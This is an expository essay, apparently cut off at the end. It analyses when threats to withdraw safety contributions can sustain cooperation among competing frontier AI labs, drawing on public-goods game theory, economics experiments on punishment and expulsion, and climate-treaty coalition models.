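# Credible Withdrawal Threats and Cooperation on Safety Among Competing AI Labs

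## Safety work as a shared good, and what a threat to withdraw does

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for customers and for the technical lead. They also spend money on safety by testing models for dangerous abilities, studying why models misbehave, guarding them against theft, and sometimes holding back a release. Much of this work helps their competitors too. If one lab publishes a test that catches a model deceiving its operators, every rival can run that test the same week. The lab that built it has paid for researchers and computing time that it could have used for other work.

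A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. Safety work invites free riding, which means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it, so labs that would all gain from more safety work can end up with very little. One remedy that needs no government is a withdrawal threat, in which each lab contributes on the understanding that it will stop if the others fall short. But a lab that carries out this threat also makes the world less safe for itself, and its rivals know this when they judge whether the threat is credible.

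### What a lab can withdraw

Below, a contribution means anything a lab does for shared safety at some sacrifice to itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists things competing labs could do together: test models jointly, tell each other about incidents and near misses, exchange methods, share computing power for safety work, and agree to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold.

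Most of these are resources. A lab can gradually cut the money, staff, computing power or disclosed findings it contributes and restore them later, and each cut saves it something immediately. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's chips among serving customers, training stronger models and safety research, so a chip taken from safety research is immediately used for one of the other two.

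Slowing down is a different sort of contribution, because the lab gives up part of its chance to lead. A lab that withdraws it speeds up, which puts rivals in more danger and makes them more likely to lose the market. Gan models three labs going through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. (Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates.) If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power and kept racing, the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. A common rule that limits every lab at once would cut it to 4.1 percent and stretch the period to 69 months.

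Part of that gap comes from an assumption that extra safety compute runs into steep diminishing returns: quadrupling it makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast. Still, the model is a useful warning against treating speed as an ordinary free-rider problem. Each lab does ignore the danger its speed creates for others. But the prize for arriving first accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. (Both are averages, since the split depends on which cause one removes first.)

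A lab can also leave an agreement or a joint body without changing its own safety work. A lab that left the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which several companies exchange safety information, could keep its research budget and would lose only what the other members send it.

### Which safety work reaches rivals

Whether a threat to withdraw affects its target depends on whether the producer can keep others from using what is withdrawn, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this test to AI. It classes published safety knowledge as a public good, since one reader's use leaves no less for the next and the producer cannot easily exclude anyone. The same applies to testing protocols, incident-response procedures, and the lower chance they bring of an accident with effects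 across borders. Chips, research funding and specialist staff are the opposite, because whoever holds them can exclude others, and a chip in use at one lab is unavailable to another.

Many can use a club good at once, but its owner can exclude outsiders. A finding that a few labs share only among themselves is a club good as long as no one else has it. The club can therefore threaten to cut off a lab that breaks its word while still sharing with the rest. A lab that stops publishing, by contrast, also deprives the labs that kept their word.

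Some safety findings also make models more capable, which gives a lab another reason to keep them private. Blomquist and colleagues count shutdown mechanisms, monitoring tools and incident procedures as fairly separable from capability. Reliability improvements and much alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend) are harder to separate, so publishing them may help a rival make its product more capable as well as safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) suggests that companies may also supply too little exploratory research, because its costs are fixed and come up front and its results spill over to others.

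Some safety work mainly benefits the lab that pays for it. Customers prefer products that work as intended, and a company that sells unsafe ones risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) find that these incentives are weaker for AI than in most industries, largely because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

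*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how incentives for safety work can differ within one market depending on whether the benefit is private or shared. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Each firm's own safety training benefits only that firm, and competition generally pushes the firms to do more of it than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier's training benefits all the firms, but the supplier recovers only part of the gain through its fees and so may do too little. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice but not catastrophic risk, where the shared benefit is largest.

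A lab could not credibly threaten to stop fixing faults that annoy paying customers, because it would fix them anyway. A threat to withdraw safety work can be credible only when the work costs the lab more than the lab itself gains from it.

### Six labs, one round

An example with small numbers makes this exact. Six identical labs each decide whether to contribute one unit of safety work. A unit costs the lab that supplies it 1 and returns 0.3 to every lab, the supplier included. Call this private return b and the number of labs n. A lab's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other five contribute:

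| Other labs contributing | Payoff if this lab contributes | Payoff if it defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

In every row, the lab earns 0.7 more by defaulting, because it saves the cost of 1 and loses only the 0.3 that its own unit would have returned to it. This holds whatever the others do, so in a single round all six default and earn 0. If none had defaulted, each would have earned 6 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.8.

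Economists call this the linear public goods game. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) formally defines the dilemma as existing when b lies between 1/n and 1, which for six labs means between about 0.17 and 1. Below that range, even a joint effort returns less than the labs put in, and above it, each lab would contribute without prompting. The table also shows that labs can gain from contributing even when some others don't. Four contributors still earn 0.2 each when the other two labs free-ride, but three contributors would lose.

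According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), one such game is equivalent to a set of two-player games, one for each pair of players. In the example, each lab in effect gives up 0.14 for each of its five rivals to provide that rival with 0.3. The equivalence holds for payoffs but not for threats. With five separate deals, a lab could end its deal with the defaulter and keep the other four. It can only withdraw a public good from all five rivals at once, which takes 0.3 each from the defaulter and the four labs that did nothing wrong.

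The example also assumes that contributions add together, which is not true of all safety work. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that depend on the weakest participant and goods that need only one breakthrough. Suppose the full return of 1.8 arrived only if all six labs contributed. A lone defaulter would then earn 0 instead of 1.5, so no lab would be tempted to default if it was confident that the others would contribute. If one lab's breakthrough were enough for everybody, five of the six contributions would be wasted, and the labs would argue about which one should contribute. A withdrawal threat matters most in the additive case.

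### When the labs meet again

Labs make this choice repeatedly, so defaulting in one round can lower a lab's payoffs in later rounds. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose all six labs follow grim trigger, a strategy of contributing until any lab defaults and then never contributing again.

A lab that goes on contributing earns 0.8 in every round. Counted from today this is worth 0.8 + 0.8δ + 0.8δ² and so on, which adds up to 0.8/(1 − δ). A lab that defaults earns 1.5 now and 0 ever after. Contributing is the better choice if 0.8/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, that is, if δ is at least about 0.47. In general:

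$$\frac{nb-1}{1-\delta} \ge (n-1)b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{1-b}{(n-1)b}$$

The numerator of the last fraction (0.7 here) is what a lab saves by defaulting once, and the denominator (1.5) is what the other labs' contributions are worth to it in each round. The more a lab stands to lose when the others stop, the less patient it needs to be for cooperation to hold. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the same condition for two players. With payoffs scaled so that a successful default earns 1 and mutual default earns 0, cooperation holds if δ is at least 1 minus the cooperative payoff. Here the scaled cooperative payoff is 0.8 divided by 1.5, or 0.53, so the threshold is again 0.47.

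δ depends on both how much a lab values next year and the chance that there will be a next round. Few companies value next year at less than half of this year, so the first factor alone would usually keep δ above the 0.47 threshold. But a lab that weighs next year at 0.9 and sees even odds that the contest will be over by then has an effective δ of 0.45, so it defaults. Askell and colleagues raised this worry in 2019, arguing that if AI progress is very fast, the labs' situation comes closer to a one-shot game and retaliation becomes a much weaker deterrent.

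The calculation also assumes that everyone sees a default as soon as it happens. Models of this kind usually make the same assumption, including the one in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (2018). If a lab could hide its default for several rounds, it would collect 1.5 in each, and the threshold would rise.

### How many labs, and how large

In his classic work *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate reward for taking part. This challenged the common belief that people with a shared interest will act on it. Small groups may provide some of a shared good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them.

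At first sight, the grim-trigger condition hardly supports him, because the number of labs makes only a modest difference if everyone punishes every default. When the total return on a unit stays at 1.8 and is spread over more labs, the threshold for δ rises from 0.33 with three labs to 0.47 with six and 0.55 with a hundred, and it never passes 0.56.

With a hundred labs, it is hard to believe that everyone would punish a default. One default lowers every other lab's payoff from 0.800 to 0.782. Under grim trigger, the other 99 labs would each give up 0.782 in every later round in response to a loss of 0.018. Olson built his theory on this point. He called a group latent if no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member, so that nobody has a reason to react when one of them stops contributing.

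Six labs form what Olson called an intermediate group. No member gains enough to provide the good alone, but each notices when another stops contributing, because a single default cuts the payoff of the remaining five from 0.8 to 0.5. Olson saw that a withdrawal threat could work in such a group, because if one member stops contributing, the burden on the rest rises and they may refuse to go on. The first member may foresee this and keep contributing, but Olson thought the result indeterminate. He added that a group can make defaults more noticeable by publicising who has contributed. This may be the book's most practical suggestion for AI labs, whose spending and methods are largely secret.

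Olson also doubted that the largest member could threaten anybody. Suppose one of the six labs earns 1.2 from each unit of safety work instead of 0.3, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose. It would contribute even if nobody else did, and it would lose 0.2 a round by stopping. The other five know this, so they can ignore the threat and leave the work to the largest lab, an outcome that Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Any lab that advertises its devotion to safety has a similar problem, because the more its rivals believe it, the less they will believe a threat to stop.

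### The first application to AI developers

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies in 2019. They treated responsible development as a collective action problem in which each company would prefer that all take care but expects to gain by cutting corners itself. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, describes a company that deploys an image recognition model before its engineers have properly tested it, because it fears a competitor will release one first.

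The paper names five factors that favour cooperation, and each has a counterpart in the six-lab example. One is trust, or confidence that the others will contribute. The other four concern payoffs. Cooperation is favoured when labs gain more if all contribute (0.8 in the example), a lab loses less by contributing alone (−0.7), a lab gains less by being the only one to default (1.5), and the outcome is worse if nobody contributes (0).

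Unlike the payoffs, trust matters only when the game is repeated. In a single round, defaulting is better by 0.7 whatever a lab believes about the others. In the repeated game, if a lab thinks the other five will either all follow grim trigger or all default from the start, then with δ at 0.5, joining in makes sense only if the lab assigns a probability of at least 87.5 percent to the first possibility. With δ at 0.9, about 10 percent is enough. Askell and colleagues note more generally that retaliation can turn the problem into something closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to take part provided the others do.

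The same dependence on belief makes cooperation fragile. OpenAI warned of negative spirals, in which lost trust leads one party to stop cooperating and the others follow. Askell and colleagues acknowledged in the 2019 paper that their table leaves out several complications. Companies can invest more or less in safety rather than either cooperating or defecting, they can fall short unintentionally, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept an agreement. Each of these makes it less clear when a withdrawal should be triggered. The researchers also did not assume that companies must race, since being first is not always an advantage.

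### Why the others may forgive

A threat is credible if its maker would still want to carry it out when the time came. Grim trigger passes one version of this test. Once the other five labs have stopped, a lab that carried on alone would get a payoff of −0.7 a round, so it prefers to stop too. No lab gains by departing from its strategy alone, even after some lab has already done so, which makes the set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium.

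But labs can talk to each other. After a default, the punishment gives all six labs 0 in every round, when they could each have 0.8. Renegotiation means agreeing to forgive the default because the punishment hurts everyone, and the five labs that kept their word gain as much from it as the lab that defaulted. If a lab expects forgiveness in the next round, it can default, collect 1.5, and then return to 0.8, which beats steady contribution at any discount factor. Every lab can make the same calculation, so the threat doesn't deter defaults if all of them expect forgiveness.

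The labs can also deter default by stopping for a fixed number of rounds and then resuming, rather than stopping permanently. A one-round stop deters default if δ is at least 0.875, a two-round stop if it is at least 0.56, and a three-round stop if it is at least 0.50, compared with 0.47 for a permanent stop. Nearly all of the deterrence therefore comes from the first few rounds. An end date also allows some forgiveness, which Askell and colleagues, drawing on research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, say keeps an error or a misreading from setting off a spiral of distrust.

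A shorter stop reduces the credibility problem but doesn't remove it, because the labs still lose 0.8 each in every round of the stop and can still agree to resume early. Economists who study climate treaties have explored punishments that only some of the parties carry out as a way around this. The length of a round also matters. If it takes a year to notice a default and respond, a three-round stop means three years without shared safety work, twice as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's racing scenario.

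The temptation to forgive also depends on what the lab has withdrawn. Stopping shared safety research leaves every lab more exposed and gives none of them a lead. A threat to speed up again is more credible. Once a rival has broken a joint slowdown, a lab that stays slow still faces the extra danger and also falls behind, so speeding up is close to what it would want to do anyway. Rivals will probably take a threat to race if they race more seriously than a threat to stop safety research if they stop theirs, even though carrying out either threat leaves everyone worse off.

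## Experiments in which people withhold, punish and exclude

When people play the public goods game for real money, most contribute something at first and less in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of what the players had. In the last round, 73 percent of the players contributed nothing.

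In the basic version of the game, a player who resents free riders can respond only by contributing less, so these experiments show what happens to a group whose only sanction is withdrawal.

### Why contributions run down

The usual explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr measured this with 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token put into a common project returned 0.4 to each member (the private return b). The students stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. A die roll then made one student's stated amounts binding in each group, so careless answers could cost money.

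Half of the students were conditional cooperators. Thirteen would give nothing regardless of what the others gave, and six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly at every level, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did.

That shortfall matters more than the free riders do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students, who also played ten ordinary rounds with new partners each time. Contributions fell in all six sessions. To find the cause, the researchers simulated groups with different kinds of players. When everyone exactly matched what they expected from the others, contributions stayed at the initial 8 tokens. When everyone instead followed the students' average rule,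 giving about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave, contributions fell steeply even though the group had no free riders. Under that rule, if a group starts at 8 tokens and its members expect each round to match the previous one, contributions fall to 4.4, then to 2.8, and settle near 1.7.

Contributions fell more slowly in real groups because the students revised their expectations gradually. Those expectations fell in response to the drop in contributions. If companies behaved like these students, shared safety work could decline even if every lab sincerely meant to do nearly as much as its rivals.

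Some groups avoid the decline. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 villagers in Honduras play ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low one, and players rarely switched between them. Villages usually finished on the high path if about 60 percent of players had contributed above the average in the first few rounds. When the others in a group contributed more in one round, a player raised their own contribution in the next by almost as much. This is close to the perfect matching that kept contributions steady in the Zurich simulations. But falls from the high path to the low one were more common than recoveries, so a group that starts badly can't count on recovering.

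### Withdrawal hits the other contributors

Fehr and Gächter note that, without a way to punish, players who want to discipline free riders can only stop contributing themselves. The payoffs in their experiment, which also used groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, show why this works badly. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors earn 24 tokens each and the free rider earns 44. If one contributor withdraws all 20 tokens, the free rider loses 8, but the other two contributors also lose 8 each, and the player who withdrew gains 12.

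A threat to withdraw is therefore easy to believe, since the player who carries it out benefits immediately. But as in the six-lab example, withdrawing hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider. The two remaining contributors now face two players who give nothing, and if they see only the group's total, they can't tell a protest from ordinary free riding. Conditional cooperators will cut back in either case, which gives the next player a reason to cut back too.

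Transparency alone does not stop free riding. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put students at Brown University into fixed groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each player was identified by the same letter throughout, and after each round everyone saw what each of the others had contributed. In the games without expulsion, contributions still fell from 67 percent of the players' money in the first round to 31 percent in the third and 8 percent in the last. Players could see who was free riding, but they could respond only by contributing less themselves, which also hurt the 14 other members of the group.

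These players knew when the game would end, which weakens withdrawal as a threat. Selfish players have no reason to contribute in the last round, so they have nothing to withhold as punishment for a default in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known end, a discount factor of only 0.5 would meet the grim-trigger condition for four players and a return of 0.4. The experiments may therefore understate how well withdrawal threats could work among patient companies with no known end date. A known ending can't fully explain the fall in contributions, though, because the Brown groups' contributions had dropped by more than half with 12 rounds still to go.

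### Punishing the free rider

Fehr and Gächter then also let players punish each other. After seeing what each member had contributed, a player could assign up to ten penalty points to any other member. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more, for a total of 30 tokens for all ten.

In the example above, a contributor who spends 2 tokens on two punishment points takes 8.8 tokens from the free rider, slightly more than withdrawing 20 tokens would, and nothing from anyone else. But punishing costs the punisher money, while withdrawing is profitable, so a player who cared only about money would never punish someone they would not meet again. By the definition of a credible threat, punishment is therefore less credible than withdrawal, although it is better targeted.

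The 112 students in the main sessions punished each other anyway, even in the last round and in groups whose members changed every round. The further someone's contribution fell below the others', the more punishment points that person received. In fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average. Most players who were punished then gave more. In fixed groups, those punished for giving less than the full 20 tokens raised their next contribution in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

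Fehr and Gächter think that anger makes the threat credible. In a separate questionnaire, they asked 33 people how they would feel about someone who gave 2 tokens while the rest of the group gave 14 to 18. The median answer was 6 on an annoyance scale from 1 to 7. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, studied what players wrote to one another and found that anger or similar feelings about low contributions drove most punishment. They also found that being punished provoked similar feelings, which led players to punish back.

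Even when punishment works, it lowers earnings at first. Groups that could punish earned about 40 percent less in the first round than groups that could not. With punishment, fixed groups were ahead by the fourth round and earned about 20 percent more in the last round, while groups with changing members needed nine rounds to get ahead. Fehr and Gächter conclude that players had to carry out the threat before it became fully credible. A group of labs that tried the same thing would lose from its early punishments before it saw any benefit.

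### Expelling the free rider

In some games, the Brown students could also vote to expel one another after every round except the last. A player left the group if at least half of the members voted for expulsion. Every member received 10 experimental dollars each round, and each person who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of a dollar. Expelled players continued in a second group, where they received only 5 experimental dollars a round.

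The table compares contributions late in the game with and without each sanction, as shares of what the players had to spend.

| Experiment | Group size and length | Without the sanction | With the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, punishment in fixed groups | 4 players, 10 rounds | 16% in the last round | 91% in the last round |
| Fehr and Gächter, punishment in changing groups | 4 players, 10 rounds | About 10% in the last round | About 62% in the last round |
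| Cinyabuguma and colleagues, expulsion | 16 players, 15 rounds | Under 20% over the last seven rounds | 98% in round 12, among remaining members |

Much of the improvement came from the threat alone. When students who had already played without expulsion learned that they could now vote to expel members, first-round contributions averaged 83 percent, before anyone had left. Those groups later expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Other groups played with expulsion twice and lost an average of 2.25 members in the first game and 1.25 in the second, when contributions reached 100 percent in several rounds. Everyone saw how many votes each player received, so even a failed vote could serve as a warning.

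The threat also had to stay in place to keep contributions up. Contributions fell in the last round, when no vote followed, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe this fall as exceptionally strong. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* tested a single vote on expulsion after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version, players could also vote on punishment after the tenth round, and this second threat raised contributions in the rounds before the vote.

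Expelling someone also costs the members who remain. Most of the people voted out had contributed something, and their average contribution in that round was just over 6 experimental dollars. Losing such a person cost each remaining member about 1.20 a round, far more than the voting fee. The group still gained because the others contributed more to avoid being expelled.

A more serious limit is that expulsion works only for club goods. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for clean air or national defence. It doesn't work for a lower risk of catastrophe either.

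Players may also leave voluntarily. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) studied games in which people could choose whether to take part, so anyone could threaten to leave a free rider. Voluntary participation increased cooperation even though the game lasted only one round. Here too, the threat depends on the free rider losing something when the other person leaves.

### When punishment leaves everyone poorer

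How well these sanctions worked depended heavily on the design of the game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and collected 147,618 decisions to contribute, punish or reward. They varied 14 features of the game at once, across 360 conditions.

Five features concerned the basic game: the size of the group (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the private return (0.06 to 0.7), whether players could give any amount or had to give all or nothing, and whether their money started in their own account or in the common fund. Four concerned information, namely whether players could chat, see one another's earnings, find out who had punished them and know when the game would end. The last five covered whether players could punish, whether they could reward, what each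 cost, and how strongly each affected its target.

The researchers paired every condition that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not. In the first wave, they ran 320 conditions once each to look for patterns. In the second, they ran 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 groups in each, having registered the conditions and sample sizes in advance.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. Alsobay and colleagues also measured groups' earnings, after the cost of all punishments, on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes). Punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

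The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely around the averages. In the first wave, punishment cut earnings by 44 percent in the worst case (from 0.78 to 0.44) and raised them by 43 percent in the best (from 0.56 to 0.80). The researchers had to pool similar conditions to get these figures because each condition had only one group. In the second wave, which needed no pooling, the worst case was again a 44 percent loss, but the best was a 29 percent gain. The 29 percent figure is probably the safer estimate of how much punishment can help.

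The researchers fitted a statistical model to the first wave to find out what separated gains from losses, then used it to predict earnings with punishment in the second. The model explained about half of the variation. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions, and none did better than the model. The academics' average forecast was hardly more accurate than guessing the same number every time. The researchers then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much worse the model's predictions became.

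| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on the results of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Improves them |
| Money starts in the common fund | 18% | Improves them if players can give any amount, worsens them if they must give all or nothing |
| More rounds | 11.5% | Improves them only if players can chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Improves them |
| Punishment is stronger for its cost | Close to zero | None that the model could establish |

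A higher private return also helped, but too little to affect the predictions much. When players could see one another's earnings, longer games helped less. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people may lose the will to punish when they see that free riders, or those who leave the punishing to others, earn more, and that they may also fear retaliation. The experiment wasn't able to separate these explanations.

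Chat may matter so much because it lets a group agree on what counts as a default and on who will respond. Without it, several players may punish the same person while another free rider escapes, or someone may mistake a fair penalty for an attack. A group of labs would find this harder, since its members would first have to establish whether a default had happened at all. More surprisingly, groups that want better results from sanctions would apparently gain more from talking than from heavier penalties, although the researchers caution that the model may have failed to detect the effect of penalties.

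Players in the games without punishment contributed 73 or 74 percent on average, far more than the players in Zurich or at Brown who had no sanction. Many of these games allowed chat or rewards, or began with the money already in the common fund, so groups without punishment can do well if they have other support.

### Shared disasters and elected sanctions

In the games so far, contributions are added together, so each default hurts the group a little. Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a collective-risk game, in which a group that misses a target may lose everything. Suppose six players have 10 tokens each and the target requires 5 from each. If the group falls short, there is a probability p that everyone loses their remaining tokens. When the other five have paid, a player who also pays keeps 5, while one who refuses can expect to keep 10 × (1 − p), so paying is better if p is above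 one half. When nobody else pays, paying achieves nothing. If p is above one half, the group can therefore settle into either everyone paying or nobody paying. Papamichalis and colleagues cite several theoretical studies that find tipping points of this kind.

The shared disaster may give players enough reason to contribute without withdrawal threats, but it also lets a stubborn player exploit the others. If p is 0.9 and one player credibly refuses to pay, the other five can cover the gap by giving 6 each, which leaves each with 4. If they withdraw in protest, each can expect to keep only 1. They would rather pay, and the player who refused keeps all 10. A threat to abandon shared safety work after one lab defaults has the same weakness if the remaining labs believe that their own work still prevents a catastrophe.

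Groups can also decide on sanctions before anyone has defaulted. Punishment is a public good, because everyone gains when free riders contribute more but only the punisher pays. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) therefore let players vote on forming an institution that sanctions free riders. According to Papamichalis and colleagues, groups with this choice often vote for sanctions or binding agreements, and free riding then falls. An institution can also keep angry members from punishing on impulse.

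How the person who sanctions is chosen seems to matter. Papamichalis and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,543 farmers in 50 Ugandan cooperatives, in which groups that elected a monitor with the power to sanction contributed more than groups whose monitor was chosen at random. The farmers had real working relationships, so the experiment resembles an industry body more closely than a game among strangers does. But they were individuals, and members of a cooperative do not usually try to drive one another out of business.

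### From student volunteers to companies

The most obvious objection to applying these results to companies is that the stakes were small. The Zurich students in the 2001 experiment earned about 21 dollars each and the Brown students about 25, whereas slowing down could cost a frontier lab billions. Papamichalis and colleagues note that experiments that raised the stakes have not found more cooperation on average. Their own players earned between 3.75 and 11.09 dollars, in places where people live on about 2 dollars a day. This suggests that the results do not depend on the money being trivial, but several days' income is still a much smaller stake than a company's survival.

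The number of players is less of a problem, since groups of 4, 5 and 16 are about the size of the group that would have to agree on frontier safety. But Fehr and Gächter hid the players' identities and kept them from building reputations, to test whether people would punish with nothing to gain. Labs know who their rivals are and expect to deal with them again, which should make it easier for them to sustain cooperation by threats than it was for the students.

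The players in these games had no competitive lead to lose, so the experiments probably understate how attractive it would be for a lab to abandon a slowdown, or to punish a rival in a way that also weakens it. A penalty that looks like a defence of shared safety may be an attempt to gain market share, and the penalised lab may well retaliate.

Companies also decide differently from angry individuals. A chief executive may resent a rival's broken promise, but a board that must justify the cost to investors could refuse to pay for a punishment that brings the company nothing. If so, labs would punish less than students do in experiments, and the threat of punishment would be weaker. Withdrawal doesn't require anger, so companies would probably find it easier to stop contributing than to punish the lab that broke its promise.

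In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Almaatouq, one of the researchers behind the 360-condition experiment, warns of a "large gap" between such games and real settings. He advises policymakers to run an experiment in their own setting if they want to know how a measure would work there. Researchers can't randomly assign frontier labs to hundreds of conditions, but they could have executives or company teams play games with a market lead at stake and imperfect information about defaults. This would test the two differences between the games and the labs' situation that matter most here.

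## Climate and ozone treaties, where leaving is the main sanction

No authority can make a country join a treaty. Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a country can also leave one by giving notice, after which it no longer has to comply. The remaining members can then stop keeping their own promises or look for something else to withhold from the country that left.

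In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett concluded that a treaty with no outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share the problem. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that a few treaties succeed, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but that most barely change what states do.

### When one departure stops the rest

Barrett tests whether an agreement is a stable coalition, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He assumes that members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) applies the test to a public goods game that covers the six-lab example, in which a unit of safety work costs 1 and returns 0.3 to every lab.

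If k labs form a coalition and contribute, each earns 0.3k − 1. Three labs would lose 0.1 each, so a coalition of three would not contribute. Four labs earn 0.2 each, and each is pivotal because the other three stop contributing if it leaves. A lab that left would get 0 instead of 0.2, so none leaves.

Adding a fifth member makes the coalition unstable. Five contributors earn 0.5 each, but if one leaves, the other four still do better by continuing than by stopping. The lab that leaves gets 1.2 instead of 0.5, so one lab leaves. The five could all promise to stop if anyone left, but once someone had, the remaining four would each have to give up 0.2 a round to keep that promise. A coalition of six fails for the same reason, since a lab that left would get 1.5 instead of 0.8.

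The stable coalition therefore has four members, and the two outsiders earn 1.2 each, six times as much as a member, so every lab would like to be an outsider. Barrett notes that if countries decide one after another, the first to choose stay out and the last have to join. A lab could exploit this by announcing early that it will never take part.

The labs would also have to know that four is the threshold. One of the four can expect 0.9 from leaving if the other three continue and 0 if they stop, so it stays only if it is at least 78 percent sure that they would stop. Real labs can hardly know the value of safety work that precisely, so a lab may leave because it wrongly thinks the others will continue.

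With four of the six labs contributing, the group still earns 3.2, two thirds of the 4.8 it would earn if all contributed. Barrett's more troubling finding is that the shortfall grows as cooperation becomes more valuable. The table shows the same calculation for a lower and a higher private return.

| Private return b | Labs in the stable coalition | Joint payoff of all six labs | Joint payoff if all six contributed |
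|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |

All six labs cooperate when safety work is barely worth its cost, because they break even only if every lab contributes. When safety work is very valuable, two labs gain enough to do it by themselves, and the other four can rely on them.

These figures assume that a lab contributes either a full unit or nothing. In a worked example published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. The stable agreement has three members. If one leaves, the other two cut 80 units each instead of 120, because there are fewer members to benefit. This response is credible because it is the best choice for the remaining two, but it is too mild to keep a fourth member from leaving. The three-member agreement achieves only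 about 12 percent of the possible gain.

Labs can also adjust safety budgets gradually, so shared research is probably closer to the ten-country example. A pause is closer to all or nothing. In the other cases FAO reports, the stable coalition ranges from nobody to everybody, depending on costs and benefits, so neither three nor four should be read as a forecast for AI.

### A punishment that some labs would rather finish

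The stability test treats joining as a single decision. When the labs interact repeatedly, they can also punish a default, but under grim trigger, where one default ends cooperation permanently, they would all gain by forgiving it. Barrett therefore looks for a punishment that the punishers would rather carry out than cancel.

He uses a strategy called Getting-Even. After a default, the defaulter must contribute for one round while the others hold back, and then everyone resumes. This works well between two players, because the injured party gets a free round and has no wish to forgive. With six labs, five hold back and receive 0.3 each from the defaulter's single unit. If they forgave the default, they would get 0.8, so they forgive. In general, n labs will carry out the punishment only if

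$$b \ge nb - 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \le 1 + \frac{1}{b}$$

With b at 0.3, the limit is four labs. Barrett finds that with other payoffs, full cooperation could hold among 150 countries or fail among three.

A punishment that fewer labs carry out can get round this limit. Suppose that only some of the other five withdraw for a round, while the rest go on contributing alongside the defaulter:

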